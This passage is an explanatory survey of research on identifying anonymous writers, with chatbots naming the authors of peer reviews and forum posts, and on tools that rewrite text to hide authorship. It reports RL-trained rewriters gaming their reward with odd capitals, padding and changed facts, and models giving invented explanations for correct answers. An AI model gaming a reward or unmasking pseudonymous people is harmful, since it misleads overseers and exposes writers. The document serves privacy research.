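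The search first matched keywords and meaning, which put the right journalist on a shortlist of 20 in 78% of cases. When the right journalist was on the shortlist, SALA ranked that person first 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. The search therefore narrowed the candidates mostly by subject, and measured style helped only modestly in choosing among journalists who covered similar stories.

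### Linking prompts to a chatbot

The prompts people type to chatbots are usually short and practical, with little room for style. Some companies offer anonymous access by passing on prompts without the user's name or network address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company that runs the chatbot could still use earlier conversations to recognise a user.

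The study used two collections of real conversations, one from 146 programmers and the other from about 25,000 users of a general chatbot. The most recent quarter of each served as the anonymous prompts, which the attacker's program compared with the older conversations. Some anonymous users had no older conversations, so the program also had to recognise when a user was new.

With its threshold set to falsely match 10% of newcomers, the program correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of the roughly 30 returning programmers. For the general chatbot, which had 500 to 1,500 returning users, it correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of them. That is much better than chance, but not reliable. At these rates, if 1,000 returning users and 1,000 newcomers sent the chatbot anonymous prompts, the program would link at most about 100 returning users to their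 own accounts and about 100 newcomers to someone else's.

Meaning embeddings worked better than character n-grams for recognising the programmers. Pham and colleagues had removed usernames, project names and file paths, but a programmer who spends months on one project keeps asking about the same problems. For users of the general chatbot, character n-grams sometimes did as well or slightly better, perhaps because people ask it about many unrelated things. Rewriting the prompts in a more uniform style hardly reduced the number of people the program recognised.

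In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that the identifying information is in people's wording rather than in what they ask for. They took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 people who had used the same general chatbot and trained a program on most of the prompts. Its first guess at who wrote a new prompt was right 64.2% of the time. Word choice alone gave 63%, embeddings of meaning with their own classifier gave 52%, and ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, gave 25%.

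Word counts also reflect the subject, since someone who asks about beekeeping 20 times will keep using the word "hive". When Patel and colleagues had a program paraphrase the prompts, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 42.9%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from words that the paraphraser kept, but much of it probably comes from the subject.

The 64% is also higher than a real attacker could expect. Every prompt came from someone whose writing the program already had, and the researchers did not limit the test to later prompts. In a larger version of the same data, Pham and colleagues found and removed many nearly identical conversations, most of them from automated programs. Patel and colleagues do not mention doing this, so some of their "users" may have been easy to recognise because they kept sending almost the same text.

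### How much of the success comes from style

Whether facts or style is more useful depends mainly on how many people the attacker has to consider. Lermen and colleagues needed only facts to reduce 89,000 accounts to a shortlist, and the journalist search, though designed around style, also relied on subject for that step. Style becomes more useful once the remaining candidates share the same facts. If any of 25 people on one ward could have written the nurse's blog, their use of commas might distinguish them where their jobs and home town no longer do.

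Using both kinds of evidence can also reduce false matches. A search by facts might confuse two beekeeping nurses in the same city, while LUAR might confuse one of them with a stranger in another country who punctuates the same way. Few people other than the true author would match on both. Lermen and colleagues suggest combining their system with an authorship embedding in future research but did not do so themselves, so their results don't show how well an attacker who used both could do.

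## How language models name a writer from a single text

A system that links accounts needs something to compare a text with, such as a pool of candidates or pages it can find on the web. Current chat models can sometimes name a writer without any such material. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Iyyer and colleagues gave five leading models one text at a time, with nothing to search or compare it with, and asked who wrote it. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right person for more than half of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews.

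### Why no comparison text is needed

To identify a writer with an authorship embedding, an attacker needs signed texts to compare it with. But a language model has already processed a large part of the public web during training. Its developers train it to predict the next token of each text and adjust its weights when the prediction is poor. Many of these texts carry the author's name, so predictions improve if the weights connect that name with the subjects, opinions and phrases that tend to appear alongside it. When someone later pastes in a new text and asks who wrote it, the model generates the name that best fits those connections. This is the likely explanation, but Desai and colleagues infer it from which writers the models can name and did not trace it inside the models.

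Anyone who can paste a text into a chat window can ask a language model who wrote it, and a writer cannot remove what the model has already learned. But the model can only name people who appear in its training data. LUAR can match two texts by a writer who was not in its training data, as long as the attacker has both texts.

### Texts the models could not have memorised

A model could name the author correctly just because it had been trained on the same text with the author's name on it. Desai and colleagues used two kinds of text to rule this out.

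The first kind, peer reviews, had never been public with the reviewers' names. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, collected 15,136 reviews from 3,342 reviewers in 2020 and kept secret who wrote which. Hal Daumé, a co-author of the study who had helped run the conference, ran this experiment with an ethics board's approval, without sharing the reviews with the other researchers, and published only overall results. The conference data makes the finding much firmer, because the study's first version relied on private reviews by just six people, as Weinberg noted.

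The second kind was new public text: Reddit comments, short stories, papers on language technology and signed journal reviews. Nearly all of it was posted after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Opus 5.5 cannot have memorised any of it. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026. The researchers removed names and bylines but left indirect clues, such as citations of the writer's own papers.

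The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Short stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
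| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

For the ICML reviews, a name counted as correct even if the model abbreviated a first name or left out a middle name. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. The low figures for journal reviews are partly due to reviewers who use AI. A detection program classified about half of the journal reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39% of the rest.

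ICML publishes the names of its reviewers without saying who reviewed which paper. When Daumé added this list of 3,672 names to the question, Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, which capped accuracy at 84.1%. So when the right name was on the list, the model picked it about nine times out of ten.

A researcher whose paper is rejected usually has several reviews to try. If Fable 5.2 had a 55.5% chance of naming each reviewer correctly, and the results were independent, it would name at least one of three reviewers correctly 91% of the time. It would also get an average of 1.3 of the three names wrong, and the researcher would have to work out which.

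### Who the models can name

ICML reviewers have public research records in a field that the web covers heavily. Reddit data show more clearly how the risk changes with how much a person writes. The researchers counted each user's posts and comments in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026.

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
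| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 69% therefore applies to people who posted more than once a day, on average, in a single community. Active users also contributed more of the test comments, which raises the overall figure of 31%. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Every comment had at least 200 words, and the short replies that make up much of Reddit are probably harder to attribute. The model named the writer of 79% of comments in a community for C++ programmers, but 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because that text improves their models' coding.

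The right answer in this test was a username, and the model had probably learned from older posts by the same account. The test shows that a model can link a new, unsigned comment to an established pseudonym. The model did not have to name the person behind the account or recognise their writing in a different kind of outlet. The ICML test is stricter in that respect, because the models must have learned about reviewers mainly from their papers and other public writing.

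Fiction followed the same pattern as Reddit. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating website, and for all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings there.

The best predictor of whether a model could name a writer was familiarity, the model's own rating, from 0 to 3, of how well it knows a name or username. The researchers asked for each rating twice, without showing the model any text, and averaged the two. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, familiarity separated the accounts it could name from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity, probably in part because a count of posts does not measure how many were in the training data.

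A writer can use this rating as a rough check on their own exposure, but a low rating is only limited reassurance. Gemini 4 Argon named the user behind 66% of Reddit comments from accounts it rated at least 1.5 and 6% of those from the rest. Yet more than half of its correct answers came from the lower-rated accounts, because there were many more of them. A rating for a common name may also reflect someone else with that name.

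Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

Users can also set how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Fable 5.2 named very familiar Reddit accounts about 90% of the time at every setting. For 19 accounts that it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it reached 8%. Nineteen accounts is a small sample, but the result suggests that an attacker who pays for more computation can identify people whom the model would miss at a lower setting.

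The nurse, with 20 signed articles, is probably nearer the bottom of these scales than the top. The private reviews by six people give a rough idea of how much a writer's position on them matters among researchers. Excluding short summaries of other reviews, Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer for 66% of the reviews by the two most senior contributors and 23% of those by the other four.

### Subject, opinions and style

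A model may identify a writer by subject, opinions or prose. In the test on 34 papers, accuracy rose from 12% with keywords to 53% with the abstract and 76% with the full text, but these results do not cleanly separate the three. For the first two figures, the researchers asked who works on the problem, not who wrote the paper. An abstract also contains some of the authors' prose, so subject alone may not explain the rise from 12% to 53%.

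Subject and author are easier to separate in peer reviews, because a reviewer writes about someone else's work. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time when given the review itself. Knowing the field barely helped, so the model must have relied on what the reviewer wrote.

A review contains much more than style, however. In one signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, the reviewer mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier. Fable 5.2 named the right person and cited both clues, along with British spelling. A rewriting tool could easily change the spelling, but the position was part of what the reviewer wanted to say.

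Citations are the most obvious clue of this kind. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but for only 17% of the others. That gap overstates the effect, because the second group includes many AI-generated reviews. When the researchers removed those, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews without self-citations rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. For papers, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 72% with self-citations and 42% without. In 2003, long before chat models, Hill and Provost identified a paper's author 40 to 45% of the time from its citations alone.

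A model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. Fable 5.2's explanations mentioned earlier research and technical reasoning more often when it was right about who wrote an ICML review, and the review's layout more often when it was wrong. But a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. For *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7 on unpublished drafts and found that many of its explanations were nonsense even when the name was right. For example, it linked a film review to Piper by claiming that the film was famously popular in a movement Piper is associated with. Piper suspects that the model detected small habits of phrasing and then invented other reasons for its answer.

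### What a confident answer is worth

Desai and colleagues also had each model give a confidence level with its answer. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. In 1,000 answers, that quarter would include about 217 right names and 33 wrong ones, and the other 750 answers would include only about 53 right names. An attacker who ignored answers below 25% confidence would therefore lose only a fifth of the correct identifications and avoid nearly all the wrong ones. Only 0.3% of all Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

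The same rule works much less well with other models. When they gave a confidence of 25% or more, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right a little over half the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that anyone can download, gave 72% of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and 93% of those answers were wrong.

Fable 5.2's 87% also depends on whose texts the attacker submits. If the writers were harder to identify, and the model confidently named only a tenth as many correctly but made confident mistakes at the same rate, 1,000 answers would contain about 22 confident right names and 33 confident wrong ones, so only 40% of the confident answers would be correct. Someone who tries the method on ordinary forum posts may get results this unreliable without realising it.

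An employer with a shortlist of suspects can get stronger evidence by not showing the list to the model. If a hospital asks only who wrote a post, and the model names one of the 25 staff who knew about the incident, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. This check fails if the post makes the hospital easy to recognise, because the model may then name whichever employee has published the most.

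Repeating the question is a poor way to check a model's answer. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 each of 1,240 Reddit comments five times and asked who wrote it. The model gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments. That answer was correct for 310 of them and wrong for 94, or nearly a quarter.

An explanation can contain accurate details and still name the wrong person. For example, it might correctly describe a nurse's published work on staffing levels but attribute the blog to the wrong nurse. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon check factual claims from other models' explanations, and some of its own, against web searches. It found support for 96% of more than 5,000 claims, although the models had been wrong about most of the reviews.

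A model may also wrongly name someone close to the real author. Piper submitted messages that a friend with little public writing had posted in a private chat group. Claude did not name the friend, but it named Piper and another member of the group, both of whom have written publicly. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits from those around them. If this is common, models will tend to wrongly name colleagues and friends who publish more than the real author does, and anyone who knows the group will find those names plausible.

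### Writing as someone else

A model that has learned enough about a writer to recognise new work may also be able to imitate that writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the community each one posted in, but no samples of their writing. They asked it to write two comments in each user's style, then gave the imitations back to Opus 5.5 as if they were real comments and asked who wrote them.

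| Accounts | Number | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and named from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not named from real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Unfamiliar, but named from real comments | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Unfamiliar, and not named from real comments | 149 | 0 |

The accounts that Opus 5.5 could imitate were mostly ones it could also recognise, which supports the idea that both abilities draw on the same stored knowledge. But the model judged its own imitations, and may have responded to a favourite topic or catchphrase it had put there itself. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool another model or people who know the user.

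Even so, the result makes a match weaker evidence of authorship. Someone who wanted the hospital to suspect a well-published nurse could post complaints in that nurse's style, and a model asked to identify the author might name the nurse.

### Earlier tests and the Buterin challenge

In 2025, Adewumi and colleagues, and separately Hicke and Mimno, found that language models could name well-known authors from their text but struggled with less popular ones. The 2026 results fit the same pattern, except that models can now name much less famous writers, such as people who have published several research papers or who post every day in a forum for C++ programmers.

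In Piper's experiment of April 2026, Opus 4.7 named Piper from 125 words of an unpublished column about a television series, while rival models suggested other columnists. It also identified Piper from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay that Piper had written 15 years earlier. Piper got the same result on a friend's computer and through the API, so the account settings were probably not responsible.

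However, such settings can produce false results. One reader who repeated the test kept getting the names of writers listed in his own saved preferences, and got Piper only after deleting them. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a model's answer included the account holder's email address when they asked about a text that person had written, so they kept personal account information away from the models in their main tests.

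Another reader suspected that Claude guesses Piper because Piper is known for playing this game. That might explain one journalist's results, but not the correct names for thousands of reviews by other people. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* noted that others had reported similar experiences but called the evidence "anecdata", which was reasonable before the tests on ICML reviews.

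In 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, publicly challenged readers to find a document about Ethereum that he had written in the 2020s and published under another name or none. He estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important as his.

Somebody found a text that Buterin had disguised in 2024 with the help of AI, and Buterin confirmed the answer. He had written the text in Chinese, translated it into English with a language model on a private computer, and corrected the translation by hand. According to Buterin, the AI recognized his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which remained because he had disguised only the prose.

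The challenge was easier than most real searches because readers already knew the author and only had to find the document, and Buterin has published an enormous amount of writing for comparison. Picking one document out of 2,000 takes about 11 bits of information, far fewer than the 29 needed to pick one person out of the English-speaking world. Buterin could also tell everyone when a guess was right, which a real target would not do. Still, his careful disguise clearly failed, even though he had done more to hide than most pseudonymous bloggers do.

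### Is pseudonymity ending?

In April, Piper expected that within a year or two a company would be able to paste in a former employee's detailed anonymous review and learn who wrote it. By November, in the article that Weinberg quotes, Piper was describing a "total erosion" of anonymous writing online, though a "still incomplete" one.

The best argument for this view is that models are improving quickly and published text lasts. Opus 5.5 named the user behind 17% of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, named 31%. People can run new models on a pseudonymous post for as long as a copy exists, so the writer must decide whether to publish without knowing what those models will be able to do. Piper's old college essay suggests that changing the subject or genre may not be enough to avoid being identified. dynomight, whom Claude 4.8 recognised from the first 1,000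 words of a draft, expects models to name ever more obscure writers from ever shorter texts. dynomight also thinks that a person's gait or way of scrolling down a page will eventually identify them, so giving up writing might not help either.

The opposing view is that these methods expose only people who have written a lot in public. Models were almost always wrong about writers they rated as unfamiliar. Fable 5.2 never named about three-quarters of the Reddit users, even though the researchers had chosen communities with long posts. No model, however capable, can link a style to a name if no text in its training data connects them, and many people have published little under their own names. Piper agrees that someone with no significant signed writing online is safe for now, and the friends in Piper's test went unnamed.

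Both sides agree that models can already name people who write a lot in public, so they mainly disagree about how much signed text a future model will need. Two findings suggest that the amount is falling. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 13% of comments by people who had posted no more than 50 times in a year, nearly twice as many as Opus 5.5, and extra reasoning helped most with accounts it had little information about. But nobody has shown that a model can name ordinary people at a useful rate from only a handful of signed texts.

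A stranger who asks a chat model who wrote the nurse's posts will probably get no name or a wrong one. That reassurance doesn't cover a hospital that has the nurse's articles and emails, because it can still compare them directly with the posts.

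## How rewriting tools try to hide an author

Obfuscation means rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify while its meaning stays the same. Let x be the nurse's draft, y a rewritten version and A the nurse's known writing. The task is to find the y that minimises

s(y, A), subject to m(x, y) ≥ μ and q(y) ≥ φ

The function s measures similarity of style, m measures how much of the draft's meaning survives, and q measures fluency. The writer chooses the minimum levels, μ for meaning and φ for fluency. Suppose the nurse sets μ at 0.8 and a tool produces three fluent rewrites. The first has a style similarity of 0.7 and a meaning score of 0.95, the second has 0.5 and 0.85, and the third has 0.3 and 0.5. The third hides the nurse best but fails the meaning requirement, so the tool should return the second, which is less similar in style than the first.

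In *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019), Bevendorff, Potthast and colleagues describe a program that looks for the paraphrase that reaches a set distance in style with the least damage to the text. The program stops when it reaches that distance. It measures style by the Jensen-Shannon distance between character n-grams, which is zero when two texts use every n-gram equally often and largest when they have none in common.

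Neither version is as exact as it looks, because the nurse doesn't know how the hospital will measure style. Tools have to use a stand-in for that measure, such as LUAR. Many also compare the rewrite with the draft instead of the author's other writing, because they then need only one text from the author. But the hospital never sees the draft, so making the rewrite less like it helps only if the rewrite also becomes less like the nurse's signed articles.

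*TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) uses another definition of success, in which a rewrite succeeds if a program that attributed the draft to its true author attributes the new version to someone else. In a closed pool of 25 staff, that person would be a colleague who didn't write the text, so a rewrite that matches nobody would serve the nurse better.

This invented paragraph from the nurse's blog will show what two of the methods change:

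> Honestly, we were short again on Tuesday night – two of us for eleven patients, which is (to put it mildly) not safe. I rang the site manager at 3 a.m.; nobody came. When I trained in Cork we'd have closed the beds, but here the beds stay open and the paperwork gets tidier.

### Disguise by hand and by translation

The oldest method is to write differently. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt tested it in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012) with people who were not professional writers and knew nothing about stylometry. The participants supplied samples of their normal writing, then wrote one passage that tried to hide their style and another that imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Attribution programs did about as well as random guessing on the disguised passages. The imitations succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the program. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports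 that disguise cut precision from over 80% to less than 10% in an experiment with forty authors.

These results are encouraging for the nurse because the participants spent little time on their disguises. But each participant disguised only one short passage, and the programs were trained only on undisguised writing. Someone disguising 30 posts has to remember not to open any of them with "Honestly". They also have to know which of their habits could identify them, and few people know how often they use "of". *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) calls disguise by hand very time-consuming and laborious.

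Software can help by pointing out the habits. A tool called Anonymouth compares a draft with other people's writing and suggests changes, such as replacing some short, rare words with longer ones that the text already uses. *A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight of the ten people in a test hid their authorship. The writer still has to make each change, so the meaning doesn't change unnoticed.

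Imitating another author gives the writer a style to aim for as well as habits to avoid. Convincing imitation is hard, even for language models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) concludes that verification programs still detect the imitation when a model is told to write as a particular author. But a failed imitation can still hide the writer, because ruling out McCarthy as the author of the nurse's post doesn't identify the nurse.

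Machine translation takes less effort. A program translates the text into another language and back, in the hope of removing personal phrasing. Brennan and colleagues found this ineffective in 2012, and Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, got only somewhat better results with a newer translator. They took 16 comments from each of 100 Reddit users and used LUAR to search for the same people among 68,000 accounts. The right account was among the top eight matches (recall at 8) 93% of the time for the original comments and still 56% of the time after translation through German and back. A program that only put the text in lower case and removed line breaks and repeated spaces or punctuation cut this to 30%.

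That second result reflects how LUAR works more than how well the changes hide an author. Neither change affected a simpler program that compared character n-grams, so an attacker who used both programs would hardly have noticed. Translation also introduces errors. In one comment, "deceptive" came back as "seductive".

Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, tries to repair the damage by adding more steps. One program on the writer's own computer translates the text from English to Spanish, then to German and back to English, and another paraphrases each line. A language model then rewrites the result in the voice of an invented person, which smooths out awkward sentences. These sentences may still be wrong, and the model isn't given the original. The paraphraser sometimes replaced a sentence with repetitions of what looks like a telephone number, and Dilworth left these in.

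### Searching for words that mislead a classifier

Instead of changing everything and hoping, a program can test each change against an attribution program. Mahmood and colleagues built Mutant-X on this idea, using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It works as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the text and replaces some words in each with words of similar meaning.
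2. It also combines parts of different copies.
3. It scores every copy by how strongly an attribution program still favours the true author and how close the meaning is to the original.
4. It keeps the best copies and starts again from those, until the attribution program names someone else.

Mutant-X needs access to the attribution program's answers, but it doesn't need to know how that program works or have any of the author's other writing. It lowered the accuracy of several attribution programs by 12 to 64%, or 37% on average, compared with 14% for three earlier tools. The largest drop came in a test with only five authors.

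Applied to the nurse's paragraph, word replacement might produce this:

> Frankly, we were short again on Tuesday evening – two of us for eleven patients, which is (to put it gently) not secure. I phoned the site manager at 3 a.m.; nobody arrived. When I studied in Cork we'd have shut the beds, but here the beds stay open and the paperwork gets neater.

The program removed "Honestly" and "rang" but kept the dash, brackets and semicolon, as well as the habit of opening with an adverb and a comma. It also made two mistakes. "Not secure" suggests a problem with the locks, and the new version puts a 3 a.m. call on Tuesday evening.

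The greater weakness is that Mutant-X is tuned to fool one particular program. Mahmood and colleagues found that it did much worse when the attacker used a different one. One reason is that Mutant-X normally stops at its first success, when the program may only barely attribute the text to someone else. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) therefore let it continue through all its rounds. The nurse has no access to the hospital's program and can only guess which one to train against.

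ALISON, a faster tool from 2024, uses grammar as well as words. According to Loiseau and colleagues, it first trains a small classifier on sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective–noun–verb. It finds the sequences that most help the classifier recognise the author, then uses a language model called BERT to replace phrases containing them. For example, it changed "I loved the whole story" to "I thoroughly enjoyed the entire story". Replacing whole phrases can change sentence patterns that would stay the same if only synonyms were swapped in.

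ALISON's results vary widely. With ten film reviewers, Loiseau and colleagues' attacker was still right 90% of the time after ALISON's changes, down from almost 100%. Each reviewer had written 1,000 reviews, so the attacker probably had many more writing habits to go by than ALISON could remove. With ten bloggers, the attacker's accuracy fell from 61% to 41%. In *I Am No One* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues used a different selection of bloggers, and F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.30.

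Such edits can also be easy to notice. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) distinguished texts altered by the tools of the time from unaltered ones with an F1 score of 0.87, because the changes made the prose less smooth.

Some edits affect only what a program reads. Dilworth inserts invisible characters into words and replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o". The words look normal to a person, but the program doesn't recognize them. Combined with British spelling, these edits worked better than translation, paraphrase or the invented persona when Dilworth tested each on Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. One essay is little evidence, however, and Dilworth acknowledges that ordinary text cleaning removes the effect. Retyping the nurse's post would also remove it.

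### Changing named traits, or choosing among many versions

A rewriting tool can also avoid depending on one attacker's program by making the text ordinary. *The Case for Being Average* (Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that measures traits such as sentence length and pushes each towards its average value, for instance by splitting or merging sentences. It then adds random changes. The method won the 2016 obfuscation task at PAN, a yearly competition in text analysis.

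The fixed rules produce odd prose, though. When Bao and Carpuat ran this program on their set of Reddit comments, recall at 8 fell from 93% to 8%, but an automatic grammar check accepted only 49% of the output. For example, the program changed "50%" to "Fifty percent", with a capital letter in the middle of the sentence.

StyleRemix (2024) replaces the rules with a language model. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (Shokri, Levitan and Levitan, 2025) describes it as working on seven traits: formality, length, sentiment, complexity, concreteness, directness and how much the text reads like a story. For each trait, the developers trained small sets of extra weights that each push the model's writing in one direction. The tool can combine these sets to suit the author, for example by making the nurse's posts more formal and less direct without changing their length.

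A writer can understand and overrule such choices, but not a search through thousands of word changes. However, the seven traits may not cover a habit that identifies the writer. Making a text more formal, for example, may or may not remove the nurse's brackets. Changing the sentiment can also alter the message, since a less negative post about unsafe staffing is a weaker complaint.

*JAMDEC* (2024) presents a system of the same name that, according to Loiseau and colleagues, rewrites a text in three steps. It first picks out keywords that carry the content. A fairly small language model, GPT2-XL, then writes many different versions that have to contain those keywords. Finally, two filters remove versions that contradict or go beyond the original, or that are ungrammatical.

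The filters address the most common fault of automatic rewriting, and the program doesn't need a sample of the author's writing or a guess about the attacker. But the filters only test meaning and grammar, so a version that passes may still be poorly disguised. The keywords can also help identify the author. "Cork" would probably be a keyword, because it is central to the nurse's last sentence.

*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a method that adds a check on style and moves further from the original wording. A model first reduces each post to a more general statement of its content and feeling. A language model then writes candidate posts in varied styles from this statement alone. An authorship network compares the candidates with the original, and the program discards the half that resemble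 it most. The program considers the account's other posts when making the final choice, because posts that are well disguised individually can still reveal the author when taken together.

The model works from the general statement, so it cannot copy the brackets in "which is (to put it mildly) not safe". Generalizing could also turn "two of us for eleven patients" into "too few staff", which would protect the nurse better but remove the evidence from the complaint.

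### Training a rewriter with a reward

Generating and discarding dozens of versions for every post is wasteful. A model can instead learn in training which kinds of rewrite score well. Bao and Carpuat, whose work the HIATUS programme helped to fund, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a program rewards the better attempts. For each Reddit comment, their model wrote eight versions. The main part of the reward was

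3 ln(style distance) + 2 ln(meaning similarity)

Style distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the LUAR vectors for the comment and its rewrite. SBERT measures how similar their meanings are. Further terms reward grammar and fluency. A version gets no credit if it is much too long or short or repeats any three-word sequence. Training then makes versions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table shows three invented versions.

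| Version | Style distance | Meaning similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.20 | 0.95 | −4.93 |
| Balanced | 0.40 | 0.80 | −3.20 |
| Garbled | 0.60 | 0.30 | −3.94 |

The average is −4.02, so training favours the balanced version, as it should. But it also slightly favours the garbled version over the cautious one. This kind of reward sets no minimum for how much meaning a rewrite must keep, only the rate at which the model can trade meaning for disguise.

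The best of these models lowered recall-at-8 to 2%, compared with 10% for the paraphraser it started from. It also made the program that compares character n-grams less accurate, even though that program was not used in its training. However, meaning similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The grammar check passed 63% of its output, although human judges rated its rewrites as grammatical paraphrases more often than those of the other tools they saw.

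Models trained like this also earn the reward in unintended ways. One version of the system wrote "haLF" and "Are" in the middle of a sentence, presumably because odd capitals change LUAR's vector without changing the meaning. Another added long, fluent digressions that made its texts almost five times as long as the originals. In an example from Bao and Carpuat, the rewrite changed "25% are half true" to "25% are false".

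Loiseau and colleagues built TAROT in a similar way, but started from a model that simplifies text, since simpler sentences leave less room for personal habits. Its reward just adds the two parts:

meaning similarity + (1 − LUAR similarity)

An unchanged copy scores 1 + 0 = 1. A rewrite that loses half the meaning but has a LUAR similarity of 0.3 scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so the model is again rewarded for losing content. Loiseau and colleagues trained two versions. They adjusted one directly towards higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original simplifier. They trained the other on pairs of rewrites, using the reward to determine which rewrite in each pair was better.

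The second version hid authors better. With 20 film reviewers, an attacker's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 17%. Simplifying the text accounts for part of such results. With ten bloggers, the simplifier cut accuracy from 61% to 32% before the extra training and to 24% after it.

TAROT's developers wanted rewritten texts to remain useful for a task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, rather than to preserve a writer's exact message. They say that someone about to publish online needs smaller edits. In their example, a reviewer had loved a story "even though it was a tad corny at times". TAROT dropped the criticism and praised the film for its action, personality and humour. A reader can still tell that the review is positive. But if the nurse's tool invented a detail about patient care, the blog would contain a false accusation.

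Researchers are still developing the approach with newer models, for instance in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025). Larger models should make fewer language errors, but the developer still decides for the writer how much the meaning may change to better hide who wrote the text.

A reward can also train a model to rewrite text in a particular style, such as a chosen author's, rather than only to move it away from the original author's style. This is called style transfer. Having a definite target should make the model less likely to produce strange capitalization. But Loiseau and colleagues note that an earlier study found style transfer ineffective for hiding authors. A model can adopt some of the target's habits while keeping some of the original author's.

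If the tool makes the nurse sound like a colleague who also writes in public, the hospital may suspect the colleague. An average style, which Karadzhov and colleagues aimed for, avoids this because it doesn't point to any particular person.

### Asking a language model

Anyone can now have a chat model rewrite a text, without training or special software. Shokri and colleagues tested how well this works for 25 people who had written film reviews, business reviews or blog posts. For each person, they trained verification programs to recognise that person's writing, then asked GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 to paraphrase the texts to hide the author. The best verifier's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 with GPT-4 and to 0.50 with Llama. The researchers didn't measure how much meaning survived, so Llama may have done better partly by changing more of the content.

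Rewriting protects some people much more than others. After GPT-4's rewriting, the verifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.01 for one film reviewer and stayed at 0.98 for another. A writer therefore cannot predict from a tool's average effect how well it will protect them.

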